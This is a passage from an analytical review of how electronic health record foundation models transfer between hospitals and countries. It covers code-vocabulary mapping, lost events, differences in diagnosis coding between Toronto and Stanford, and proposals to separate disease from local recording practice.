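The shared token helps because the model doesn't have to learn what a value refers to. If values have their own tokens, "top tenth" can follow thousands of different codes, and the model has to learn from the data that it means high blood sugar after glucose and possible kidney failure after creatinine. The two designs performed about equally on records with all values removed. Adding the values back raised the shared-token models' scores by 0.009 and the others' by almost nothing.

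Lee and colleagues found the same advantage in models trained on data from adults in Boston, with significant gains in six of eight outcome groups, so it isn't limited to children. Shared tokens also reduced the compute needed for pre-training in Toronto by about 40%, because the sequences were shorter.

Numeric tests should rarely produce a result that has no token. Each of the ten bins holds about a tenth of Toronto's results, so a common test will normally have all ten tokens. When a known test does have an unknown result, that result has no token, which could make shared tokens transfer badly.

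The result for time is harder to interpret. Guo, Lee and colleagues suspect that the age-based encoding became tuned to the time patterns in children's records and was therefore unreliable for adults. This is plausible because an 18-year-old has lived about 6,600 days and a 54-year-old nearly 20,000. But the Boston test had far fewer outcomes, and its interval reaches 0.005, the lower bound of the SickKids interval, so some of the benefit may remain.

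Developers who want to share a model could leave age out of the time encoding. At SickKids, models that used only the order of events scored just 0.003 below those that used age in days. Developers could also count time from admission, which starts at zero for every patient regardless of age. Lee and colleagues found this slightly better than gap tokens in all eight groups of outcomes, though significantly so in only four. They did not test whether it transfers to another hospital.

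The workflow result is narrower than it seems. The Boston data in this study had no separate events for orders and specimen collection, so the models could not use those steps there. Training with the steps evidently did no harm when they were absent. The models might still have trouble at a hospital that records the same steps at different points in the process, a question Guo, Lee and colleagues leave open.

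### Why performance fell so little

The Toronto model lost 70% of the events, but on average it scored only 0.027 below the local model. The Stanford model had lost 31% of Boston's events in 2024 and scored 0.022 below a local model, on a somewhat different set of outcomes.

The choice of outcomes is part of the explanation. Ten of the thirteen were abnormal blood results, such as low sodium. A patient's earlier blood results predict later ones well, and numeric results were the events most likely to survive. The researchers also trained the heads in Boston, so the heads could adapt to the events that remained.

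The *PORTER* experiments show how much the missing events mattered. Guo, Vettese and colleagues replaced the fixed vocabulary with a text encoder, a separate language model that turns each event's written description into a vector. The words "Alzheimer's disease" then produce a usable input even if no Toronto patient had the diagnosis. The model receives numeric values separately, as positions within the hospital's own normal range where the record gives one. The researchers pre-trained the resulting model on SickKids patients and compared several versions on 36 Boston outcomes.

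| Model | Average AUROC in Boston |
|---|---|
| Toronto, fixed vocabulary, 69% of events dropped | 0.810 |
| Toronto, all events, with numbers | 0.823 |
| Toronto, all events, without numbers | 0.804 |
| Toronto, all events, with numbers but random vectors for descriptions | 0.812 |
| Boston, trained from scratch | 0.848 |

Restoring every event closed only about a third of the gap to the local model, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as differences between sick children and sick adults.

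The numbers seem to have mattered more than the missing names. A model with every description but no numbers did slightly worse than the fixed-vocabulary model, which had less than a third of the events but kept their binned values. A model with numbers and random vectors did about as well as the fixed-vocabulary one. Writing the numbers into the descriptions as text didn't help (0.801), which suggests that expressing values as positions within a local normal range is a good way to carry them between hospitals.

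These comparisons may understate the value of the lost codes. Thirty-three of the 36 outcomes were again abnormal blood results. And although the text encoder can represent Alzheimer's disease, the rest of the model cannot have learned from pre-training on children what usually happens to people who have it.

Another test in the same study used the same SickKids patients but replaced the OMOP names in their records with the hospital's own names, which left only two descriptions in common. The same mismatch can occur when a hospital trains a model on its research database and then runs it on live data. The text-based model's average fell from 0.884 to 0.848, compared with 0.873 for a model trained on the hospital's own names. With random vectors, the average was still 0.780, although almost all of the vectors had not appeared in pre-training. The number, timing and values of the events, along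 with whatever the new heads could learn from the unfamiliar vectors, were enough to produce that result.

### What the average leaves out

The drop was larger than the 0.027 average on the outcomes that matter most to patients. For death in hospital, Guo, Lee and colleagues report scores of 0.883 for the Toronto model and 0.932 for the local one. In pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the Toronto model wrongly ranked the survivor as higher risk 11.7% of the time, about 70% more often than the local model (6.8%). For long stays, the Toronto model scored 0.785 and the local model 0.833.

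One unusual result also narrows the average gap between the Toronto and local models. The Toronto model appeared to predict high haemoglobin better than the local model (0.723 to 0.659), but only 88 of 58,403 admissions had that outcome, and the test set contained only some of those 88. Excluding this result widens the average gap from 0.027 to nearly 0.035.

In the *PORTER* comparison, reading every event raised the score for predicting deaths only from 0.886 to 0.895, still far below the local model's 0.932. But the fixed-vocabulary Toronto model outperformed the local one at predicting abnormally small red blood cells, 0.856 to 0.766, this time with 2,392 cases.

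Even a result for a single outcome can hide a serious failure. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.900 for death, and 2% of the patients who die have a disease recorded only by a code the model cannot read. If the model ranks those patients no better than chance against the survivors, the AUROC falls to 0.98 × 0.900 + 0.02 × 0.500 = 0.892, a drop as small as the gain from shared tokens.

Guo, Lee and colleagues break down the lost events by type, not by patient, and measure performance only by AUROC. *FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) also compares models on calibration and on performance across patient groups, which makes such failures easier to detect.

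The tokenization study also lacks a simple local model for comparison. In 2024, gradient boosting trained on Boston's own records outperformed the Toronto model. Without a similar test here, the new model's average of 0.815 does not show that a Boston hospital would benefit from borrowing it.

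## Moving representations between countries

Hospitals in Stanford, Toronto and Boston record diagnoses, drugs and tests in broadly similar ways. Outside North America, drug catalogues, billing rules and the usual reasons for keeping a patient in hospital can differ.

*A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer* (2023) describes an early attempt to move a model from Denmark to the United States. Its developers trained the model on Danish patients' disease histories, then applied it to US veterans. They transferred the whole predictor, including the task head, and changed only the diagnosis codes, which they mapped from one country's system to the other's. The AUROC for cancer within three years fell from 0.879 in Denmark to 0.710 in the veterans. A model trained from scratch on the veterans' data reached only 0.775, so well over half of the drop came from a harder prediction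 problem. The remaining 0.065 came from using a model trained in another country.

More recent projects have carried over only the encoder and trained new heads in the receiving country.

### A Californian model in an Italian hospital

In *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) used CLMBR-T-base, the Stanford model from the Toronto and Boston study, to predict how long patients would stay at the Maugeri research hospital in Pavia. From 99,884 admissions between 2012 and 2025, they excluded palliative care, day-hospital visits and stays under 24 hours, which left 81,371 admissions of 52,585 patients. The frozen encoder received each patient's Maugeri records up to midnight on the day of admission, including those from earlier admissions.

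The hospital's records were available in OMOP, but that was not enough. The Stanford model's vocabulary has 26,249 tokens, and Maugeri's database contains hundreds of thousands of different codes. Nicora and colleagues therefore used the links that OMOP stores between codes, which connect a code to its equivalents and to broader "parent" codes:

1. If the Italian code is in the model's vocabulary, use it.
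2. If not, follow a link to an equivalent or broader code and look again.
3. Stop after three levels. If there is still no match, the event is lost.

Suppose a patient's record contains "fracture of neck of left femur", a broken hip. In a simplified, invented hierarchy, the first step up is "fracture of neck of femur", the second "fracture of femur" and the third "fracture of lower limb". If only the last of these is in the vocabulary, the patient gets the same token as somebody with a broken ankle, who will probably go home much sooner. The limit of three levels prevents a code from being replaced by one so general that it means almost nothing, but later steps in the process cannot recover the detail lost in the replacement.

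With this method, Nicora and colleagues matched 98.23% of diagnosis codes, 74.75% of procedures, 68.79% of laboratory tests and 35.61% of drugs. A match three levels up the code hierarchy counts the same as an exact one in these percentages, so the model may have received less than 98% of the diagnostic detail. After matching, the hospital's records were represented by 4,017 different tokens, about 15% of the model's vocabulary. Some of this narrowness came from the original data, in which 55 codes accounted for half of all recorded diagnoses.

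Nicora and colleagues attribute the poor match for drugs to the fine detail of drug catalogues and to differences between European and American medicines. The poor match is a particular problem in oncology, where the chemotherapy regimen largely determines how long a patient stays in hospital.

Coverage also depends heavily on the mapping method and on how the records were coded beforehand. The same vocabulary covered far fewer of UK Biobank's codes.

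### A small margin over counting codes

For comparison, Nicora and colleagues trained models on simple counts of how often each code appeared in a patient's record. They tried gradient boosting and a small neural network on both the counts and the embeddings, and measured performance by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the logarithm of a patient's length of stay, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. Because of the logarithm, predicting 5 days for a 10-day stay is as bad as predicting 20 for a 40-day stay.

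| Patients tested | Best R² from code counts | Best R² from embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| All departments | 0.685 | 0.705 |
| Trained on earlier years, tested on the COVID-19 era | 0.608 | 0.65 |
| Rehabilitation | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Oncology | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Patients with a single admission | 0.726 | 0.797 |
| Patients with repeated admissions | 0.679 | 0.618 |

Much of the overall R² comes from differences between departments. The median stay was 2 days in surgery and 22 in rehabilitation, so a model can explain a good part of the variation in length of stay by identifying rehabilitation patients. A regression that used only age, sex, department and the number of recent admissions reached an R² of 0.5. Within departments, the embeddings reached 0.569 in surgery and 0.599 in the mixed group of general departments. They did better than counts in surgery, but counts did better in rehabilitation,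 which had 40% of the admissions.

The overall advantage of embeddings is very small when measured in days. The best model on embeddings had a median error of 3.0 days, and the best on counts had 3.1, a difference of about two and a half hours. The choice of head made a larger difference, as gradient boosting on the same embeddings had a median error of 3.5 days, the worst of the four combinations.

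The embeddings were better for patients with one admission and worse for those with several, and in both cases the 95% intervals do not overlap. This is the oddest result, because a model that processes a patient's whole history in order should be most useful for patients who have a history. Nicora and colleagues suggest that patients who keep coming back may be more varied, or that their old records may be less relevant, but they call these explanations speculative.

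A hospital could not simply use embeddings for one group and counts for the other. First admissions make up about 65% of the 81,371 admissions, but the "single admission" group is only 44% of the test set. That group therefore seems to include only patients who had no other admission at any point in the study, and a hospital cannot know on the day a patient arrives whether they will be admitted again.

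Nicora and colleagues conclude that the model "effectively generalizes" to an Italian setting. This is right in the sense that a frozen model from California, given coarsened codes and about a third of the drug vocabulary, produced embeddings that predicted far better than age, sex and department did. The embeddings' advantage over counts was also larger, at 0.04, when test patients came from a later period than training patients.

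A hospital deciding whether to borrow a model needs to know whether the borrowed model would do better than a simple model of its own, and in Pavia the margin was 0.020. The simple model was also at a disadvantage. It used codes from earlier admissions only if the Stanford vocabulary covered them, a restriction no hospital would impose on itself, and it counted tests without using their results. At Stanford, boosting with richer inputs matched CLMBR-T-base. Nicora and colleagues did not pre-train a local model or continue pre-training the Stanford one, so their study does not show whether continued pre-training would help in Pavia as it did in Toronto and Boston.

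The paper also reports that a clustering algorithm sorted the embeddings into three groups with median hospital stays of 7, 12 and 21 days, and interprets this as a sign that the model organises Italian patients by clinical severity. The groups could equally reflect the patients' departments, given how much stays differ between departments.

Nicora and colleagues write, more bluntly than in their conclusion, that the errors "remain too large to support clinical deployment at this stage". In rehabilitation, half of the better embedding model's predictions were off by more than 6.5 days, which would make it hard to plan beds.

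### Taiwanese insurance claims and Boston patients

In *Bridging the EHR Divide*, Zhang (2026) transferred medical representations from Taiwan to the United States. Zhang trained them on Taiwan's National Health Insurance Research Database, which holds the claims that hospitals, clinics and pharmacies submit for payment. The training data covered 3.99 million patients from 1996 to 2013 and contained 7.92 billion tokens for diagnoses, procedures and drugs, but no test results.

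Zhang's encoders are not general-purpose. There is a separate one for each outcome, and its pre-training uses Taiwanese patients whose outcome is known. The training procedure takes two patients, i and p, who both went on to have the outcome, and makes this quantity small:

−log [ exp(hᵢ·hₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(hᵢ·hₐ / τ) ]

Here h is a patient's embedding, 256 numbers scaled to length 1, and a runs over all the other patients in the same training batch. The quantity is small when i is more similar to p than to the rest. τ is 0.07, so a patient with a similarity of 0.9 counts about 17 times as much as one with 0.7. The standard version of this method also pulls together patients who did not have the outcome. Zhang left that out because people who survive 90 days may have nothing else in common.

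The first target was MIMIC-IV, the Boston dataset. Zhang compared three starting points for the same network: random weights, the Taiwanese encoder, and an encoder pre-trained the same way on MIMIC-IV's own training patients. The table shows the AUPRC for each; these values can be compared only within a row.

| Outcome | From scratch | Pre-trained in Taiwan | Pre-trained in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
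| Death within 90 days | 0.503 | 0.569 | 0.593 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.554 | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.421 |

The Taiwanese encoder achieved 73% of the gain from local pre-training when predicting death and 65% when predicting long stays. Even local pre-training barely improved predictions of readmission. This is a good result for a model trained on insurance claims from another continent, none more recent than 2013. Still, local pre-training did better with less than a tenth as many patients.

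Two features of the experiment limit what a hospital can infer from it. Zhang froze the encoder for only the first three passes through the Boston training data and then trained it together with the head, so the results do not show how well the Taiwanese embeddings would work unchanged. The experiment also did not include a boosted model on code counts for MIMIC-IV, which would probably have been a stronger baseline than the transformer trained from scratch.

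The labels are also unusual because they had to be based on claims data. A patient counts as having died only if the next hospital stay ended in death within 90 days of the first admission. A patient who goes home and dies there is labelled a survivor. Zhang applied the same definition in Boston, so the comparison is consistent, but the definition does not capture 90-day mortality as a doctor would understand it.

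### Matching codes by their names

For MIMIC-IV, Zhang could use direct mappings between code systems. The second target, Stanford's public test set EHRSHOT, was harder because it mixes SNOMED, LOINC, the drug vocabulary RxNorm and other systems, and many of its codes had no ready-made Taiwanese equivalent. Zhang matched those codes by the text of their descriptions.

A language model turns each code's description into a vector. The software compares the vector u of an American code with the vector v of each compatible Taiwanese code, using the cosine similarity u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. It picks the most similar Taiwanese code and keeps the match only if the similarity is above 0.8.

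Matching codes by the similarity of their descriptions can produce wrong matches, because two descriptions may share most of their words and differ in the one that matters. "Type 1 diabetes without complications" and "type 2 diabetes without complications" are nearly identical, as are the descriptions of many opposites, such as high and low potassium. If the correct Taiwanese code is missing or oddly worded, a code with a similar description can be chosen instead, with a similarity well above 0.8. A wrong match is arguably worse than a dropped code, because it adds a disease or a drug that the patient never had.

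Several American codes can also map to one Taiwanese code. This is sometimes harmless, as when two strengths of the same tablet become one drug, but it can merge things that doctors need to keep apart, such as potassium measured in blood and in urine.

Zhang counted how often multiple source codes matched the same Taiwanese code. At a cut-off of 0.7, SNOMED codes matched 7,838 different Taiwanese codes, 63% of which had exactly one match. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 increased that share to 93% but reduced the number of Taiwanese codes matched to 3,329. At the chosen cut-off of 0.8, 6,463 Taiwanese codes were matched, 72% of them exactly once. Laboratory tests did much worse, with two-thirds of the Taiwanese codes matched to LOINC tests at 0.8 having more than one source.

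Zhang points out that these figures measure ambiguity, not correctness, since a code's only match can be wrong. *ArcMAP* (2026), a project to standardise terms in Britain's National Health Service, measured correctness. The best text-embedding model it tested ranked the right standard code first for 92.9% of medications but only 37.0% of laboratory tests. Claude 3.7, a general language model, reached 43.8% for laboratory tests. These error rates may not apply to Zhang's matches, because Zhang used a different embedding model and a similarity cut-off would remove some of the errors. But the names of laboratory tests are evidently hard to match, and earlier results from Toronto and Boston suggest that test results are among the most useful information for a model.

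On EHRSHOT, Zhang's encoders outperformed the best published baseline at predicting new diagnoses of all five diseases tested, with only 16 patients who developed the disease and 16 who did not. For heart attacks, their AUPRC was 0.153, compared with the baseline's 0.118.

The comparison is not quite even, because each encoder had already been trained on Taiwanese patients with and without the same disease. Zhang acknowledges this and ran a check with about 400,000 Taiwanese patients. Ordinary supervised training on the Taiwanese labels scored 0.116 for heart attacks, hardly better than random starting weights (0.112). The new training method scored 0.144, so access to the labels alone doesn't explain the result.

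The Taiwanese patients with pancreatic cancer could have had another cancer before, but the comparison patients had no cancer of any kind. An encoder could therefore do well in pre-training by recognising any history of cancer.

The advantage shrank or reversed as the number of Stanford's own labels increased. With all of Stanford's labels, models trained only on local code counts did much better on pancreatic cancer (0.472 versus 0.305) and lupus (0.179 versus 0.093).

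The clearest failure was in predicting admission to intensive care, where the Taiwanese encoder scored 0.138 with all labels and CLMBR-T-base scored 0.324. Zhang suggests that the course of a disease is similar everywhere, while admission and discharge depend on local practice and the number of beds. That is plausible, but long stays also depend on local practice, and predictions of them transferred fairly well to Boston. The missing test results may matter just as much, since doctors often send patients to intensive care because of their latest results.

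### Pre-training on both countries at once

A developer with records from both countries can align the codes before pre-training. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes EHR-FM, a model trained on records from more than 3 million patients in the same Taiwanese database and 2 million in several US states.

They converted everything to four international or American code systems, one each for diagnoses, procedures, laboratory tests and drugs. They used official conversion tables where these existed. For about 4,700 remaining Taiwanese codes, many described in a mixture of Chinese and English, they used Claude Haiku 4.5 to find the closest match, which took 15 minutes and cost about $11. They discarded matches that the model had rated as low-confidence. They tried looser text matching last, and codes that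 still had no match kept their own tokens.

The alignment merged 85,245 Taiwanese drug codes into 3,566, or about 24 to 1. Most of this merging probably helps, because Taiwan has hundreds of billing codes for paracetamol alone and a model would otherwise have to learn each one separately. The merged codes come from ATC, which classifies drugs by active substance, so they don't record differences in strength or form. This loss matters little for most predictions, but it matters more when a high dose is a sign of severe disease.

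Sun and colleagues tested EHR-FM on six new diagnoses in EHRSHOT, after using official tables and text matching to align Stanford's codes. EHR-FM had a higher AUROC than CLMBR-T-base at nearly every sample size from 1 to 128 positive examples, even though CLMBR-T-base was pre-trained at Stanford. Sun and colleagues describe this as strong few-shot generalisation despite large differences in population and coding.

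That is an achievement, but new diagnoses are the weakest area for CLMBR-T-base. On the same six tasks with all labels, Hegselmann and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.707 for CLMBR-T-base and 0.758 for boosting on detailed counts. Two-fifths of the patients in EHR-FM's training data were American, so the result does not show how well a model trained only on Taiwanese data would perform.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues pre-trained a small version of EHR-FM on different data mixtures with the same total number of tokens, then fine-tuned it to predict 11 cancers and cardiovascular diseases in US patients.

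| Pre-training data | Average AUPRC, US patients |
|---|---|
| None | 0.290 |
| 6 billion Taiwanese tokens | 0.316 |
| 100 million US tokens, repeated 60 times | 0.325 |
| 3 billion Taiwanese tokens and 100 million US tokens, the latter repeated 30 times | 0.334 |

Training on 6 billion tokens of Taiwanese records helped, but less than training repeatedly on 100 million tokens of US records. Combining the two gave the best average score. The combination raised the score for all five cardiovascular diseases but did worse than US data alone for kidney cancer (0.026 versus 0.055). Foreign records therefore seem useful for supplementing a developer's limited local data, but poor as a replacement for it.

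Zhang's study comes from the same university as much of this work and uses the same Taiwanese database, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. Both also moved representations only towards the United States. A hospital may be unable to try EHR-FM because Sun and colleagues plan to give the weights only to researchers who have obtained their own approval to use the Taiwanese data. They also call the alignment of codes "an open challenge".

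### Using words in place of codes

The alternative is to avoid mapping codes altogether and give their descriptions to a language model, as Hegselmann and colleagues did in UK Biobank.

Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions across countries*, use the language model more sparingly. It converts each code's description into a vector once, and a smaller model learns from sequences or sets of these vectors. They trained the smaller model on UK Biobank to predict death and 21 diseases, and tested it on Finnish patients and at Mount Sinai in New York. Its average gain in C-index, a measure similar to AUROC for outcomes that unfold over time, was 88% larger in Finland and 47% larger in New York than the gain of models without language information. These figures are relative, so the absolute gains may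 still be small. The method remained useful when the datasets did not share a format. According to *Semantic Models Improve EHR Risk Transfer*, a trade-press summary, the predictions still need recalibration in each new population, and all three countries are wealthy.

Neither approach deals with records in several languages. In *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026) combined seven datasets, mostly from intensive care: four from the United States and one each from the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. They turned every event into a line of text and used a language model to translate the Dutch and German words into English one at a time. They then trained a single network on all seven datasets to predict deaths, long stays, kidney injury and abnormal test results.

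The combined model's average AUROC was 0.788, compared with 0.774 for a model trained on the same seven datasets using 48 variables that researchers had matched by hand. But separate models for each hospital, using those 48 variables, averaged 0.780, so the combined model improved on local training by 0.008. In Amsterdam the combined model scored 0.762 and the local one 0.761, and in Bern both scored 0.813. The gain was larger at the Austrian hospital, where the combined model scored 0.765 and the local one 0.756.

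Translation itself added very little. The combined model scored 0.784 without it, and the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. This may be because the Dutch and German records already contained a good deal of English, along with abbreviations that needed no translation.

Hur and colleagues also simulated a new hospital with little data by training on one dataset and fine-tuning on 10% of another. The text-based model did about as well as the one with hand-matched variables, and neither was consistently ahead. The text-based model's advantage is therefore mainly that it saves labour, because nobody has to decide which entries in two code lists correspond.

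The matching still takes place, but inside the language model, where it is harder to inspect. Hur and colleagues did not measure translation errors, and they warn that rare clinical terms may suffer most. A word-by-word translator can also miss a meaning that depends on the whole phrase. With a mapping table, a hospital can at least look up a particular code's match and correct it.

Replacing codes with their names does not necessarily improve training either. When Sun and colleagues did this and pre-trained from scratch, the AUPRC for breast cancer in US patients fell from 0.177 to 0.114. After the first word or so of a code's name, the model could fill in the rest from memory, so training mostly taught it names and very little about patients. Starting from a model that had already learned general English raised the AUPRC to 0.151, still below the 0.177 achieved with codes. Hegselmann and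 colleagues avoided this problem by using an already trained language model without further training on records.

Even a perfect translation or mapping works only if doctors in both countries use each term for the same kinds of patients. Doctors at two hospitals in the same country do not always do this.

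## Two children's hospitals that record the same conditions differently

Even when a hospital maps every code correctly, a shared model can still make errors on its records, because hospitals differ in how often their staff enter the codes. In *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024) measured this difference between SickKids in Toronto and Stanford's children's hospital in California, whose records helped to train CLMBR-T-base.

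Guo, Morse and colleagues chose seven conditions that a blood test can reveal, so that they could check for them without relying on diagnosis codes. For each admission, they noted whether any test result crossed fixed thresholds for a mild, moderate or severe abnormality, and whether the record contained at least one diagnosis code for the condition. They included 59,298 admissions at SickKids and 24,639 at Stanford between June 2018 and August 2022. They excluded newborns because Stanford's hospital has a maternity unit with many healthy newborns. The remaining patients at the two hospitals were similar in age (a median of 6 at both) and sex, and few died (0.5% of admissions at SickKids and 0.8% at Stanford).

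The table shows the share of admissions at each hospital with a diagnosis code and the share with at least a mildly abnormal result, using the same thresholds at both hospitals.

| Condition | Abnormal result, SickKids | Abnormal result, Stanford | Code, SickKids | Code, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury (high creatinine) | 7.6% | 14.0% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| High potassium | 5.7% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
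| Low blood sugar | 6.5% | 8.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Low sodium | 10.4% | 22.9% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Low neutrophils (neutropenia) | 8.2% | 7.8% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Anaemia | 35.8% | 46.4% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| Low platelets | 11.9% | 15.6% | 0.3% | 8.7% |

Stanford's patients had more abnormal results for most conditions, but the difference was far too small to explain the gap in diagnosis codes. After adjustment for age group and repeated admissions, the odds of a code were between 2.2 times (neutropenia) and 18.4 times (high potassium) as high at Stanford as at SickKids. For mildly abnormal results, the odds ratios ranged from 0.9 to 2.6. Severe neutropenia was more common at SickKids, in 3.9% of admissions against 2.6%, yet SickKids had fewer than half as many neutropenia codes per admission.

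Sensitivity here is the share of admissions with an abnormal result that also have the code, and specificity is the share of admissions without an abnormal result that also lack the code. Guo, Morse and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 0.203 and an average specificity of 0.984 across conditions, severity levels and three groups of patients (those at the two children's hospitals and Stanford's adults). A code is therefore decent evidence that a patient has the condition, but a missing code is only weak evidence that the patient doesn't have it.

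The code's sensitivity was lower at SickKids than at Stanford's children's hospital. SickKids had 7,061 admissions with low platelets and only 192 with the code, so at most 2.7% of the admissions with low platelets had the code, compared with at most about 55% at Stanford.

Codes at SickKids were also a poor guide to which wards had more abnormal results. At Stanford, wards with more abnormal results had more codes, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.87 depending on the condition. At SickKids, the correlations ranged from 0.01 for low blood sugar to 0.36 for anaemia.

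Part of the gap may come from the databases. SickKids used its own data warehouse and Stanford used OMOP, and Guo, Morse and colleagues searched each for relevant codes in a different way. The source of the gap hardly matters for a shared model, because the model receives whatever the database contains.

### The blood tests depend on the hospital too

SickKids ran all seven tests less often per day in hospital than Stanford did. Untested children count as free of the condition, so some of Stanford's extra abnormal results may reflect extra testing. Blood results are a far better standard than codes, but they can still miss conditions in children who weren't tested.

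The two hospitals also use different reference ranges for laboratory results. By local ranges, high potassium was more common in admissions at SickKids (9.2%) than at Stanford (6.5%), and so were low platelets (18.0% against 15.6%). With a common threshold for each test, both abnormalities were more common at Stanford. A model that receives results as "high", "normal" or "low" would therefore rank the hospitals in the wrong order on both.

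This complicates the approach in *PORTER*, where Guo, Vettese and colleagues scaled each value to the local normal range, with 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top. Suppose one hospital's range for platelets is 150 to 400 and another's is 180 to 400. A count of 165 becomes 0.06 at the first hospital and −0.07 at the second, even though the children are equally ill. The approach suits a move from children to adults, whose normal values really differ. It should work less well where the ranges differ only by convention.

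### What a model infers from a missing code

Take two hospitals with 10,000 children each, of whom 1,000 have low platelets. Hospital A enters the code for 55% of them and Hospital B for 3%, close to the ceilings at Stanford and SickKids. Neither enters it for anyone else. At both hospitals, 10% of children with low platelets go on to bleed seriously, as do 1% of the others. (The bleeding rates are invented.)

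| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the code | 550 | 30 |
| Children without the code | 9,450 | 9,970 |
| Share of those without the code who have low platelets | 4.8% | 9.7% |
| Risk of bleeding without the code | 1.4% | 1.9% |

A model trained at Hospital A on this code alone estimates the risk of serious bleeding at 10% for children with the code and 1.4% for those without it. At Hospital B, it predicts about 145 serious bleeds, but 190 occur. It also classifies 97 of the 100 children who bleed because of low platelets as low-risk, compared with 45 of 100 at Hospital A.

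The usual correction for prevalence changes nothing here, because the bleeding rate is 1.9% at both hospitals. Training a new head at Hospital B corrects the average predicted risk by raising the prediction for children without a code to 1.9%. The new head still cannot identify the 970 uncoded children with low platelets, because the code does not distinguish them from other uncoded children.

The example also assumes that staff choose at random which patients to code. If Hospital B's staff enter the code only for their sickest patients, children with the code are at higher risk there than at Hospital A, and the borrowed model underestimates their risk as well.

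A real model would usually have the platelet count too, so it could work without the code. The danger is greater for conditions that no routine test detects, such as depression, because a code may be the only structured record of them. The comparison between SickKids and Stanford would also be hard to repeat for those conditions.

Missing codes cause a second problem when the code is the outcome. A head trained to predict a diagnosis code partly learns which patients the staff give that code. Zhang used codes as labels for the Taiwanese encoders, so the patients labeled as not having a disease must have included some who had it. Pre-training then pushed their representations away from those of patients with the code.

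### How coding habits enter an embedding

Pre-training makes the problem harder to detect. If a diagnosis code follows a low platelet count about half the time at the source site, a model can reduce its loss by learning to predict when the code is recorded, perhaps from the ward or the length of stay. Whatever patterns help become part of the embedding, and heads that predict other things use that embedding too. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) describes next-token training as fitting the dynamics of care and the process of documentation more than the patient's state of health.

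Money is one influence on what staff record, because a hospital paid according to its codes has a reason to record every complication that raises the bill. Guo, Morse and colleagues mention national differences in coding as a possible cause of their results, but they did not test this.

There is better evidence from English general practice. *Identifying potential biases in code sequences in primary care electronic healthcare records* (Beaney, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) covers 3.1 million patients with 7.7 million newly diagnosed long-term conditions. English practices receive about 10% of their funding through a scheme that rewards good care of certain conditions. After the first diagnosis, doctors entered an average of 1.03 further codes a year for conditions in the scheme and 0.32 for the rest. This doesn't prove that the money caused the difference, because the scheme may cover conditions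 that need more appointments.

The variation between practices remained substantial after Beaney and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex, ethnicity, local deprivation, number of conditions and year of diagnosis. Practices that entered many codes for conditions in the payment scheme also entered many for other conditions (a correlation of 0.88), which looks more like a general coding habit than a response to particular payments. Beaney and colleagues did not test any predictive model. But a model that processes codes in sequence will treat five asthma codes differently from one, and in these data the number of codes depends partly on where the patient is registered.

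Recording also changes over time. Conditions diagnosed in 2019 had 21% fewer codes in their second year than those diagnosed in 2015, because the second year fell during the pandemic. American hospitals replaced version 9 of the ICD diagnosis codes with version 10 in October 2015. Kiser, Eilbeck and colleagues (2022) count 56 codes for type 2 diabetes across the two versions in *Standard Vocabularies to Improve Machine Learning Model Transferability*. A model pre-trained on both versions may learn to associate an old code with the treatments of its time as well as with the disease. Mapping to OMOP's standard codes reduces this problem, but a broad old code and its narrower successors can still become different tokens.

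The receiving hospital cannot detect these recording differences from the model, because neither the weights nor the vocabulary shows how often sick patients at the source site received a code. A published list of code frequencies would not be enough either. If 8.7% of the source site's admissions have a code for low platelets and 0.3% of the target site's do, the source site may have had sicker patients or more diligent coders. Guo, Morse and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations only because they had test results from both hospitals.

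### Separating disease from local practice

Lasko and colleagues argue that developers should expect clinical models to fail at new sites. They point out that such failures date back to Homer Warner's 1961 model for diagnosing congenital heart disease, the first of its kind, which failed on outside data. They blame some failures on experimental mistakes that careful developers can avoid, such as overfitting or training on information from after the moment of prediction. They consider other failures inherent, because the causes of disease and recording habits vary between sites. They know of no experiment that measures which type matters more.

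They propose two models instead of removing the inputs that vary between sites, because nearly everything in a record depends on local practice and too little would be left. Let C and E be the true causes and effects of a patient's disease, O the recorded observations, S the decisions about what to record, T the site and Y the outcome.

- A process model estimates P(C, E | O, T, S), the patient's true state given the record. Each site trains its own.
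- A disease model estimates P(Y | C, E), the outcome given the true state. All sites share it.

If the first model's estimates are accurate enough, the site has no further influence on the prediction. Errors let it back in.

In the platelet example, Hospital B's process model would estimate a 9.7% chance of low platelets when the code is missing, while Hospital A's would estimate 4.8%. The shared disease model gives a bleeding risk of 10% for children with low platelets and 1% for those without. For a child without the code at Hospital B, the combined risk is 0.097 × 10% + 0.903 × 1%, or 1.9%, which is correct.

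But Hospital B can get to 9.7% only if it knows that its staff code 3% of affected children. To find that out, it needs true platelet counts for at least a sample of patients, and this requirement is the main obstacle to the proposal.

The best evidence in its favour comes from a setting without that obstacle. A model that used retinal scans to refer patients with eye disease had an error rate of 5.5% on the type of scanner it was trained on and 46% on another type. Its developers had split it into a part that outlined the layers of tissue and a part that made the referral. Retraining only the first part on the new scanner's images reduced the error rate on those images to 3%. They could do this because they knew what the hidden variables were and could label them by hand, which nobody can do for everything that might be wrong with a hospital patient.

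Lasko and a colleague also tried to infer hidden variables without labels. They extracted 2,000 from a large set of records and used them to predict liver transplants ten years ahead. The strongest predictors matched the leading causes of liver cancer in the correct order. This result is encouraging, but it does not show that the variables would mean the same thing at a second hospital.

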